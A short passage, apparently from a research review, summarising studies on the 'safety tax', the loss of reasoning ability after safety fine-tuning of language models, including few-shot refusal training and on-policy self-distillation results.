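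Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to produce effective refusals. This makes an adjustable default more plausible, since a developer could restore the reasoning first and then add the refusals back with few examples. But their results concern preventing the tax, and don't show how many examples the damaged model, at 18.5%, would need to recover.

In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Erichson and Dong (2026) train the model on answers it writes itself instead of fixed answers. A frozen copy of the model, whose prompt includes extra safety context, supplies the target probabilities for every token. With matched data, this balanced safety and reasoning better than training on fixed answers, by 8.85 points for a model with 1.5 billion weights and by less for larger models. They found that the weight updates were concentrated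 on the early tokens that determine whether the model complies, which may be why the later reasoning degrades less.
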